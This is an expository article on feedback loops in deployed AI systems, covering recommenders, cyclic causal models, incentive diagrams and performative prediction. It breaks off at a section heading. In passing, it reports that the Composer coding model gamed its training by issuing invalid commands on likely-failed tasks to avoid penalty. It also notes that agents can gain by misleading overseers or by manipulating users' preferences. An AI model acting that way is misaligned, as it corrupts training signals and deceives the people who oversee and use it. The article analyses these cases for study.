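# Feedback Loops in Deployed AI Systems and the Limits of Acyclic Analysis

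## What is a feedback loop in a deployed AI system?

A feedback loop is a chain of influence by which a system's output later affects the same system's input, memory or training. For example, a music streaming service uses a recommender, a program that chooses which songs to offer next. A listener plays a few and skips the others, the service logs this and trains the recommender on the log, and the retrained recommender chooses the next songs. After enough rounds, the log reflects both the listener's tastes and the recommender's earlier choices.

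Loops of this kind are common in deployed AI systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list several: algorithms whose house-price forecasts influence house prices, language models whose text ends up in the training data of later models, and AI models that developers use to evaluate the safety of other AI models. Yet much of the reasoning about such systems traces influence only once, from data to model to outcome, and omits how outcomes affect the system in turn. This *single-pass analysis* is easier and good enough for many purposes, but some of its conclusions hold only if outcomes do not feed back into the system.

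### Causal graphs and cycles

Researchers draw chains of influence as *causal graphs*. Each variable is a point, or node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when a change in the one directly changes the other. For the music service four nodes are enough:

model → songs offered → songs played → play log → model

If you start at the model and follow the arrows, you arrive back at the model. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) defines such a *cycle* as a path along the arrows from one node to another, plus an arrow from the last node back to the first. A directed graph with no cycles is called a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. If the music service stopped training on its log, the last arrow would disappear and the graph would be acyclic.

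Acyclic graphs are much easier to calculate with. If each node has an equation that gives its value in terms of the nodes pointing to it, one can start with the nodes that have no incoming arrows and work forward. This gives exactly one solution for any set of outside influences. A cycle has no such starting point, and its equations may have many solutions or none. For example, the pair x = y and y = x has infinitely many solutions, while the pair x = y + 1 and y = x has none. Bongers and colleagues point out that a cyclic model with exactly one solution may no longer have exactly one after an intervention on one of its variables. This is a problem because causal models are meant to predict the effects of interventions.

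This convenience helps to explain why much research on causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causal graphs from data, assumes that there are no cycles. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij, 2020) describes this habit and proves that Fast Causal Inference, a standard algorithm designed for acyclic systems, still gives correct output on purely observational data from a certain class of systems with feedback. Analysts can also keep the acyclic tools by *unrolling* the loop, which means drawing a separate copy of each variable for each time step, so that Monday's log affects Tuesday's model and no arrow points backwards.

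### The one-way picture

In the textbook account of machine learning, developers collect data, train a model on part of the data, test it on the rest, and deploy it if the test goes well. No step leads back to an earlier one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the version behind many automated decisions. A bank knows certain features of a loan applicant, such as income and credit history, and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. The bank trains a model on past applicants to predict this, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The simplest rule is to lend if the predicted chance of repayment is above a threshold.

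This picture depends on the assumption that all the data come from one fixed probability distribution. A model's score on test data is a good guide to its later accuracy only if later cases resemble the test cases.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital readmissions to explain how deployment can break the assumption. A model flags a discharged patient as likely to return, the hospital arranges extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The hospital's records now contain a patient who had all the signs of high risk but was not readmitted. A new model trained on these records could classify such patients as not needing follow-up. Prediction whose use changes the data it is about is called *performative prediction*. In ordinary drift, the data changes for reasons other than the model's use, such as an ageing population changing who arrives at the hospital.

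Engineers call a one-way system *open-loop* and one with a return path *closed-loop*. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies these terms to automated decisions. Retraining a model creates a loop only when the new data depend on the model's earlier decisions. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from the people it lent to, so the old model's decisions select the new model's data and close the loop. If the bank could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it turned away, its new data would not depend on its decisions through this route, and the system would remain open-loop however often the bank retrained.

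### What carries the influence back

Pagan and colleagues sort loops by the stage of the pipeline that a decision reaches: who applies, what those people are like, how the system measures them, what happens to them, or which cases enter the training data. Another way to sort loops is by what carries the influence back to the system. The carrier affects how fast the loop runs and where someone could cut it. The four main carriers are the world and its records, the model's weights, the model's context or memory, and the people who use the system.

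Some feedback loops pass through the world and its records. A lender that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate makes some of them more likely to default, and those defaults then enter the record. This loop can take as long to complete as the loan takes to default. For language models, the most important record is the public web, which supplies much of their training text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from archived web crawls and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Text from one generation of models can therefore enter the training data of the next, months or years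 later.

The 24% is a share of web pages, and the share of training data could be quite different. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The figure was under 12% on the most heavily linked sites. How much of this text reaches a new model depends on what its developers choose to keep.

A feedback loop can run through a model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. When developers train a model on records of its own use, its earlier behaviour affects its new weights. Recommenders do this fastest. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance recommendation system in which the loop runs from the user to the server that runs the model, then to the machines that train it, and back through the server to the user. Training in large batches makes this loop slow. Monolith instead trains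 continuously and sends updated weights to the live model at intervals of minutes.

More recent systems vary in how often they update. The recommender in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) learns each day from that day's user activity. Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) report in *Gryphon-v2* that the model at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, is scheduled to update every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes, so the live model has typically learned from events less than an hour old.

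Some language models now work in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes code. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests edits while a programmer types, Cursor reported that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

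A fault in such a loop can have effects that are hard to foresee from the model alone. Composer often has to issue commands, for instance to read a file, and at first the training process discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalized for failing. Jackson and colleagues removed this advantage by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

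A feedback loop can also run without any change to the model's weights. A language model works from a stretch of text called its *context*, which includes what it has already written. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, also responds to the results of its actions: it edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message its edit caused, and edits again. One round may take seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, and that by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes. A single stretch can contain many rounds. If the agent also saves notes and retrieves them in later tasks, a practice known as *agent memory*, its outputs can become inputs again after the original task is over.

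**The people who use an AI system** adapt to it, and then supply it with new questions, clicks and text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted podcast conversations for words that ChatGPT favours. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" was about 44% higher than they would have expected without ChatGPT. In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative.

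This carrier can pick up a habit in minutes, though spreading it through a population takes months. It can also drop the habit. "Delve" later fell below its expected level in the same podcasts, around the time people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues measured only the effect of models on people, which is half of a loop. Their data do not show whether the changed speech then altered any later model.

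Feedback often travels through more than one carrier. Hearing more jazz may change a listener's taste so that they come to like it, and the extra plays also enter the log and, through training, affect the model's weights.

### Reinforcing and damping loops

What a loop does over many turns depends on how much of a change survives each trip round. The simplest mathematical model has one line:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

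Let x(t) be the average number of jazz tracks in a listener's feed on day t. Let b be the number of jazz tracks the service's editors add every day regardless of what is in today's feed, and let a be the number of extra jazz tracks in tomorrow's feed for each one in today's. In this example, b = 1 and the feed starts with no jazz.

If a = 0.5, the feed contains 1 jazz track on the first day, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A value of 2 stays at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A state that the loop maps back to itself is called a *fixed point*. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving gives the fixed point b/(1 − a) for any a other than 1. Each pass through the loop multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a, so here the distance halves each day. A feed that started with 10 jazz tracks would go to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, also approaching 2. A loop that shrinks disturbances like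 this is called *damping*.

If a = 1.1, the same start gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.641, and by day 50 the total is over 1,100. This loop is *reinforcing*: each trip around the loop enlarges any disturbance. The formula still gives a fixed point of −10, but no feed can contain −10 tracks, and the sequence moves away from that point from any other starting value. A loop that has a fixed point may therefore never reach it.

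When a is negative, the sequence overshoots in alternating directions. With a = −0.5, the swings shrink and the sequence settles at two-thirds. With a = −1.1, the swings grow without end, as they do when a controller overcorrects. In this model, the loop is damping if the absolute value of a is below 1 and reinforcing if it is above 1.

When a loop has several arrows, as most do, a is the product of the effects along them. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a survey of methods for inferring causal graphs, gives the matching condition for linear systems, which is that the product of the coefficients around a loop must be smaller than 1 for the equilibrium to be stable. Suppose each extra jazz track offered leads to half an extra play, and each extra play leads to one more jazz track the next day. The product is 0.5 and the loop settles. If engineers make the recommender more responsive, so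 that each play adds 2.2 tracks, the product becomes 1.1 and the effect grows with each pass around the loop, even though listeners behave exactly as before.

Real loops do not grow forever, because they eventually reach a limit. In a feed with room for 50 tracks, the runaway sequence would reach that limit on day 19. Pagan and colleagues note that such limits can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without bound. They prefer to ask whether and where a system settles, rather than label its feedback "positive" or "negative". Some authors use those words to mean amplifying and weakening, and others to mean good and bad. Even the first sense can mislead here, because a = 0.5 returns a change in the same direction, which many engineers would call positive feedback, yet the loop settles.

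A feedback loop that settles can still produce a bad result. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users who received no relevant recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The platform began with 496 users from one group and 504 from another that was less interested in the item on offer. After 10,000 steps, the second group was down to 89 users, and the numbers stayed there.

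Loops can be useful, and engineers often build them on purpose. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so an error triggers its own correction. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it cannot respond if somebody opens a window. Recommenders can also correct themselves. In another of the simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations produced new clicks, which updated its estimates, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. This worked because the simulated clicks accurately reflected what users wanted.

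## Can a loop be removed by drawing it out over time?

A feedback loop can be unrolled into an acyclic graph with one copy of each variable per time step. If this loses nothing important, analysts can use larger acyclic graphs instead of a separate theory of feedback. This matters for AI safety because researchers use acyclic graphs to work out what a system could gain by influencing the world around it, including its users.

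### Reading incentives off a graph

Their main tool is the *causal influence diagram*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, a utility node for a quantity it maximises, and a structure node for anything else. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it chooses. No arrows leave a utility node. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on this definition to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

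The diagrams help to find variables that an agent could gain by influencing. Take an agent that already makes the best possible decision. Now give some variable X the value it would have had under a different decision d, and leave the decision's other effects as they were. If this changes the expected utility, and does so for every optimal way of deciding, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. In symbols, the condition is

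E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the utility and X_d is the value that X takes under decision d.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, and without one, no choice of numbers can produce it.

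### A recommender drawn twice

Suppose a music service chooses between a pop song and a jazz song on Monday and always offers jazz on Tuesday. Its utility is the expected number of plays over the two days. On Monday the listener would play the pop song with probability 0.5 and the jazz song with probability 0.4.

In the first diagram, the listener's taste affects what they play, but nothing the service does affects their taste:

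Monday's song → Monday's plays ← Monday's taste → Tuesday's taste → Tuesday's plays

The chance of a play on Tuesday is 0.4 whatever happened on Monday. Offering pop on Monday gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 expected plays and offering jazz gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the service offers pop. No path runs from Monday's song through taste to plays, so the service has no incentive to influence taste.

The second diagram has one more arrow, from Monday's song to Tuesday's taste. Suppose offering jazz on Monday raises the chance of a play on Tuesday to 0.6. Pop still gives 0.9 expected plays, but jazz now gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the service offers jazz. If Monday's song stays jazz but the listener has the taste they would have had after pop, expected plays fall from 1.0 to 0.8. This meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive on Tuesday's taste.

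An incentive in this sense need not change what the service does. If playing jazz on Monday raised Tuesday's chance only to 0.45, jazz would give 0.85 and the service would still choose pop. There would still be an incentive under the definition, because pop on Monday combined with the taste produced by jazz would give 0.95 rather than 0.9. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

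Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make the same comparison for recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement. They first draw a diagram they call "naive", in which a state recording recent clicks leads to a recommendation, then to a new state and a reward. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on the next article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the clicks do not capture. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because reading can change them.

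With that arrow in place, a path runs from a recommendation through later interests and clicks to reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that the path does not prove a recommender will learn to manipulate anyone, although one did in their simulation.

### The objection that unrolled loops are acyclic

Both music diagrams are acyclic, and so are both of Kasirzadeh and Evans's. The second in each pair shows the incentive without a cycle, because the effect of Monday's song comes on Tuesday. These diagrams illustrate the strongest objection to treating feedback as a special problem, which is that causes come before their effects, so any real loop unrolls into an acyclic graph, and an analyst who misses a loop has simply drawn a bad diagram.

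Unrolling also works for loops that never reach equilibrium. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) uses the example of glucose, which makes the pancreas release insulin, which in turn lowers glucose. Unrolling this loop lets the modeller represent any stretch of the process.

The objection holds if the diagram contains everything it needs, which in practice means the return arrows, enough time steps and the retraining process.

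Leaving out a return arrow can produce a false conclusion even about passive data. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) considers two agents who each cut their own quantity by half a unit for every unit the other supplies, as competing producers might. A modeller who draws only an arrow from each agent's own circumstances to its quantity would conclude that the two quantities are independent once those circumstances are known. In equilibrium, however, their partial correlation after controlling for those circumstances is −0.80.

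A diagram with too few time steps can omit a path even when every arrow is right. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's second diagram, a recommendation at step 1 changes interests at step 2, which change the recorded clicks at step 3. A two-step diagram would contain no path from recommendation through interests to reward. Three steps are enough to find the path, but may not show how large the effect becomes. For example, two feeds that follow the earlier rule x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 1, one with a = 0.9 and the other with a = 1.1, contain 1.9 and 2.1 jazz tracks after two days. The first will level off at 10, while the second will grow until the feed is full.

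How far the diagram must extend also depends on how many steps of reward the agent optimizes for. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the path test to an unrolled diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on the states and rewards of every later step. The agent they propose gets a reward only for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It therefore has no control incentive on anything beyond that step, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

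Retraining is easy to leave out because diagrams usually treat the model as fixed. Everitt and colleagues propose a way to remove a recommender's incentive to influence opinions: reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's changed opinions then no longer lead to utility, and the incentive disappears. But suppose engineers refit the preference model every week on that week's clicks, and the recommender's objective includes future weeks. The path returns:

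posts → opinions → clicks → refitted preference model → next week's predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues specify that the preference model must predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click. Ordinary refitting on live clicks violates this condition, but engineers would have a good reason to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that an outdated preference model would serve someone poorly if they became interested in politics for their own reasons.

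So the error usually comes from truncating the graph rather than from making it acyclic. Single-pass analysis still has this fault because it truncates the graph by definition.

### Loops faster than the time step

Unrolling works only if some delay in the loop is at least as long as one time step. Suppose a recommender updates every ten minutes and an analyst has only daily totals. Tuesday's model affects Tuesday's plays, and Tuesday's plays affect Tuesday's model, so the daily graph still contains a cycle. A graph with ten-minute steps would remove the cycle, but it would need 144 copies of each variable per day and data recorded every ten minutes. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) recommends cyclic models when the data are coarser than the fastest loop, as they are here, and for questions about where a system settles.

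Some models also treat part of a system as adjusting instantly. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) has an example from mechanics. Damage to a material changes its stress, the stress changes how the whole object deforms, and the deformation causes further damage. The researchers place some of the feedback across time steps, but this larger loop acts within a single step. When they fit the model to data, they can cut the loop by treating the measured deformation as fixed. But an intervention would change the deformation, so to predict its effect they have to solve the whole loop at once.

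### Solving the loop as a set of equations

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and random outside influences. A solution is a set of values that satisfies all the equations. Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a cyclic model needs extra conditions to guarantee that a solution exists and is unique.

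The equations alone do not specify how a system reaches its solution, or whether it does. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes a long-standing approach, due to Strotz and Wold and to Spirtes, which requires the equations to have a unique stable fixed point. One can then treat the equations as update rules and apply them repeatedly to the current values until those values stop changing.

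Two equations are enough to show why stability matters:

X = aY + 1

Y = bX

Let *X* be the number of jazz tracks a service offers and *Y* the number of plays they receive. The service offers *a* tracks for each play, plus one that editors always add, so *X* = *aY* + 1. Each offered track gets *b* plays, so *Y* = *bX*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *X* = *abX* + 1, so *X* = 1/(1 − *ab*) whenever *ab* is not 1.

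Let a = b = 0.5, and start with no plays. The first pass gives X = 1 and Y = 0.5. Those plays lead to more offers, so the next values of X are 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328, approaching 1.333. A single-pass analysis stops at 1, a quarter below that limit. The error grows with the strength of the loop. If ab were 0.9, X would settle at 10, and a single pass would still give 1. The single-pass figure would be correct if someone cut the arrow from plays back to offers.

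Now let a = b = 1.2. The formula gives X = 1/(1 − 1.44) = −2.27, and this is the only solution. But starting from no plays, the process gives 1, 2.44, 4.51, 7.50 and so on, growing without limit, and the unrolled graph gets each of these values right. Solving the cyclic equations without checking stability also gets the direction of change wrong. If the editors add two tracks instead of one, the solution moves from −2.27 to −4.55, which suggests that more editorial jazz leads to less jazz in the feed, when it actually leads to more.

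The same distinction applies to any number of linear equations. Collect the coefficients in a matrix B, so that V = BV + ε, where V is the list of variables and ε the outside influences. *Anchor regression* (2018) shows that if B is small enough, repeated updating converges to

(I − B)⁻¹ε = ε + Bε + B²ε + …

where I is the identity matrix. The successive terms carry the outside influences along one arrow, then two, and so on. In an acyclic graph every path ends, so the sum has finitely many terms and always converges. In a cyclic graph it may not.

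Dadgostari and Nazemi separate the condition for a unique solution from the condition for convergence. The equations have a unique solution if and only if the determinant of I − B is not zero. Updating converges from any starting point only if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the example, the determinant is 1 − ab and the spectral radius is the square root of ab. For a = b = 1.2 these are −0.44 and 1.2, so the equations have a unique solution, but the process does not approach it. *backShift* (2015), which presents a method for learning cyclic graphs from data, allows for such unstable solutions in its theory but calls them "arguably of little practical interest".

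When a loop settles, the cyclic equations can give an answer that a short unrolled graph would miss. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain makes water flow out faster at first. The falling water level then lowers the pressure until the outflow again equals the inflow from the tap. Drain size therefore affects outflow in the first few seconds but not at equilibrium.

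### Interventions can remove the solution

To predict the effect of an intervention, the analyst replaces the equation of the altered variable and solves again. In a cyclic model there may be nothing to find. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables and random outside influences e₁, e₂ and e₃:

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Substituting the third equation into the second cancels x₁ and leaves x₂ = e₂ + e₃. The other two values follow, so the model has exactly one solution. If someone fixes x₃ at 1, the first two equations become x₁ = x₂ + e₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 1 + e₂. Together they require 1 + e₁ + e₂ = 0, which has probability zero because the influences are independent normal variables, so the intervened model almost surely has no solution. Fixing x₂ at 1 as well breaks the remaining loop and makes the model solvable again.

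An acyclic model cannot fail in this way, because an intervention only removes arrows into the altered variable and so never creates a cycle. A cyclic model can fail if the altered variable had been keeping the others stable.

In a milder version of the problem, the system still has a solution, but it is no longer stable. For example, the jazz feed with a = b = 1.2 could have a filter that removes 0.9 tracks from tomorrow's feed for every track in today's. Each track then leads to 1.44 − 0.9 = 0.54 tracks the next day, and the feed settles at about 2.17. If an engineer then freezes the filter so that it always removes the number of tracks it was removing at 2.17, a feed of 2.17 still stays there. But one extra track now becomes 1.44 extra the next day and keeps growing, whereas the working filter would shrink it to 0.54. For this reason, Blom and colleagues state their results about interventions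 on the assumption that the system converges to a unique equilibrium both before and after the change.

### Loops with several solutions

Some loops have more than one solution. Suppose a service offers whichever genre the listener last played, and the listener plays whichever genre the service offers. The equations hold if both choose jazz, and also if both choose pop. According to *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025), earlier frameworks left the probabilities undetermined in such cases, so any split between the two solutions was acceptable.

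The method of Ferradini and colleagues assigns a single distribution. It cuts the loop at some variable and puts a random guess in its place, which makes the graph acyclic. It then computes everything else, including the value the cut variable should have had, and keeps only the runs in which that value matches the guess. For the two genres, this gives each solution a probability of one half. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on where one cuts the loop, and they give a graphical test for which variables are independent. The method covers variables with finitely many possible values, and it leaves the probabilities undefined if no run matches.

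The even split is a poor forecast for a deployed system because the starting point decides the outcome. A feed that starts with jazz stays with jazz, and an unrolled graph that includes the starting point gives the right answer.

The rule can also change the probabilities of variables outside the loop. In another of Ferradini and colleagues' examples, two variables in a loop copy each other's value, 0 or 1, and each has an outside switch that, when on, makes it reverse the value it copies. If exactly one switch is on, the equations contradict each other. The method discards those runs, so the two switches always end up in the same position, even though they are set by independent coin tosses and nothing in the loop affects them. In a real system with one switch on, the values would flip on every trip round the loop, and an unrolled graph would show this.

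## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal replies to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices and Herbert Simon about elections. All three asked whether a published forecast can still come true after people react to it.

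Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and some voters then drift towards the underdog, so that the actual share is 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 0.6 produces a share of 0.48 and is wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 produces 0.5. Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. When the outcome is plotted against the forecast inside a square, the curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must cross the diagonal. The forecast equals the outcome at that crossing, which is called a fixed point. This proof gives no efficient way to find the fixed point in larger problems, and it fails if the curve can jump.

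### Models that shape their own data

A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and it is usually imperfect even when nobody reacts to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory for this case. Let θ stand for the model's weights, also called its parameters. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once that model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

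PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes this number through both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training accounts only for the effect through the predictions, because it treats the data as fixed.

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any available model on the data it produced. If developers deploy a stable model, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back. A stable model is therefore a fixed point of *repeated retraining*, in which each new model minimises the loss on the data that the previous one produced.

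In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model to θ. The basic theory assumes that the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) put it in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. This is a reasonable approximation for a navigation app, because yesterday's advice has little effect on today's traffic, but a worse one for a music service, because listeners' tastes carry over from one model to the next.

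### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of model with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the direct effect of the feature, and ε is how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. Suppose both are 0.2. Before deployment, θ is 0 and the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1 and 30% of the time when X = −1. Ordinary training on these data gives θ = 0.2, so the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. But once the model is in use, the actual probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26.

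Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, and another round gives 0.248. Each new θ is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one, the same rule as in the jazz feed with a = b = 0.2. The sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point the model predicts 0.75 when X = 1, and heads comes up 75% of the time.

The stable model makes honest predictions, but another model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use squared loss, (outcome − prediction)². Its expected value is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the true probability and the prediction. Since X² = 1, both values of X give the same result:

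PR(θ) = [1/4 − (μ + εθ)²] + [μ + εθ − θ]²

PR(θ) = 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 here. The table compares the three models on tosses with X = 1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
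| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated because it predicts heads with probability 0.833 when the true probability is 0.767. This exaggeration adds 0.0044 in squared error, but it also makes the coin more predictable, lowering the variance by 0.0086 compared with the stable model. Reporting the true probability would minimise expected squared loss for a forecaster with no influence on the coin, but one with influence can do better by exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to achieve a low loss *learning*, or fitting the current data, and *steering*, or changing the data to make it easier to predict.

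A model can also steer the outcome by understating a probability. If ε is −0.2, so that the coin moves against the prediction, the optimal model predicts 0.643 when X = 1, while the true probability of heads is 0.671. The lower prediction shifts the coin less, which leaves it more predictable.

Ordinary retraining would replace the optimal model with a worse one. With ε back at 0.2, a developer who deploys θ = 0.333 and collects new data will find that θ = 0.267 fits those data better, with a loss of 0.179 instead of 0.183. But once the developer deploys the new model, the coin's odds move back towards even and the loss rises to 0.186. Each later round also appears to improve the model when measured on the current data, but the sequence ends at the stable model, with a loss of 0.1875.

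### When retraining settles

Repeated retraining settled in the coin example because the coin responded weakly to the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as probability moved times the distance it travels.
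- The *smoothness* β limits how much the data affect training. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most β.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes. A larger γ gives a sharper minimum.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

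The proof follows a change once round the loop. Take two models a distance r apart. Their data distributions differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεr. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, a difference of that size can move the minimum by at most βεr/γ. Retraining therefore turns two models r apart into two models at most ρr apart, where

ρ = εβ/γ

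If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together. If one of them is the stable model, which retraining does not change, the other approaches it, and after k rounds the distance between them is at most ρᵏ times the original. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of the original. The condition ρ < 1 is the damping condition for linear loops, with ε as the strength of the arrow from model to data and β/γ as the strength of the arrow from data back to model.

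All three conditions matter. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a loss that is linear in θ, where θ ranges from −1 to 1 and the only data point is εθ. Deploying θ = 1 produces a positive data point, for which the best model is −1, and deploying −1 produces a negative one, for which the best model is 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is, because a linear loss has no curvature and its minimum jumps from one end of the range to the other when the data point changes sign.

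The theorem suits populations that respond gradually. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines in proportion to the weight the model gives each feature. A small change to the model therefore changes those features only slightly.

### Decisions made at a cutoff

Many institutions use a cutoff to decide when to act on a prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In an extreme version, the cutoff is 0.5, every student has the same record, and students graduate if and only if they get help.

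If the model predicts 0, the school helps everyone and everyone graduates, so retraining gives a prediction of 1. Then nobody gets help and nobody graduates, so retraining gives 0 again. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable model exists because any prediction below 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1 and any other prediction leads to an outcome of 0. In a plot of outcome against prediction, the curve jumps over the diagonal, where the two would be equal. The optimal prediction is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25.

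The convergence theorem does not apply to this school because the school's sensitivity has no finite bound. Raising the prediction from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the outcome from 1 to 0, a shift 500 times as large as the change in the prediction. This ratio grows without limit as the two predictions approach the cutoff from opposite sides.

When a decision depends on a cutoff, a small change in scores affects outcomes less if the scores are spread out. Suppose 1,000 students have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a new model lowers every score by 0.01. About ten more students fall below the cutoff and get help. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 0.3, the school gains about three graduates, and the outcome distribution moves by only 0.3 times the change in the scores. The effect is largest when many people score close to the cutoff and the decision strongly affects their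 outcomes.

### Finding a single stable model

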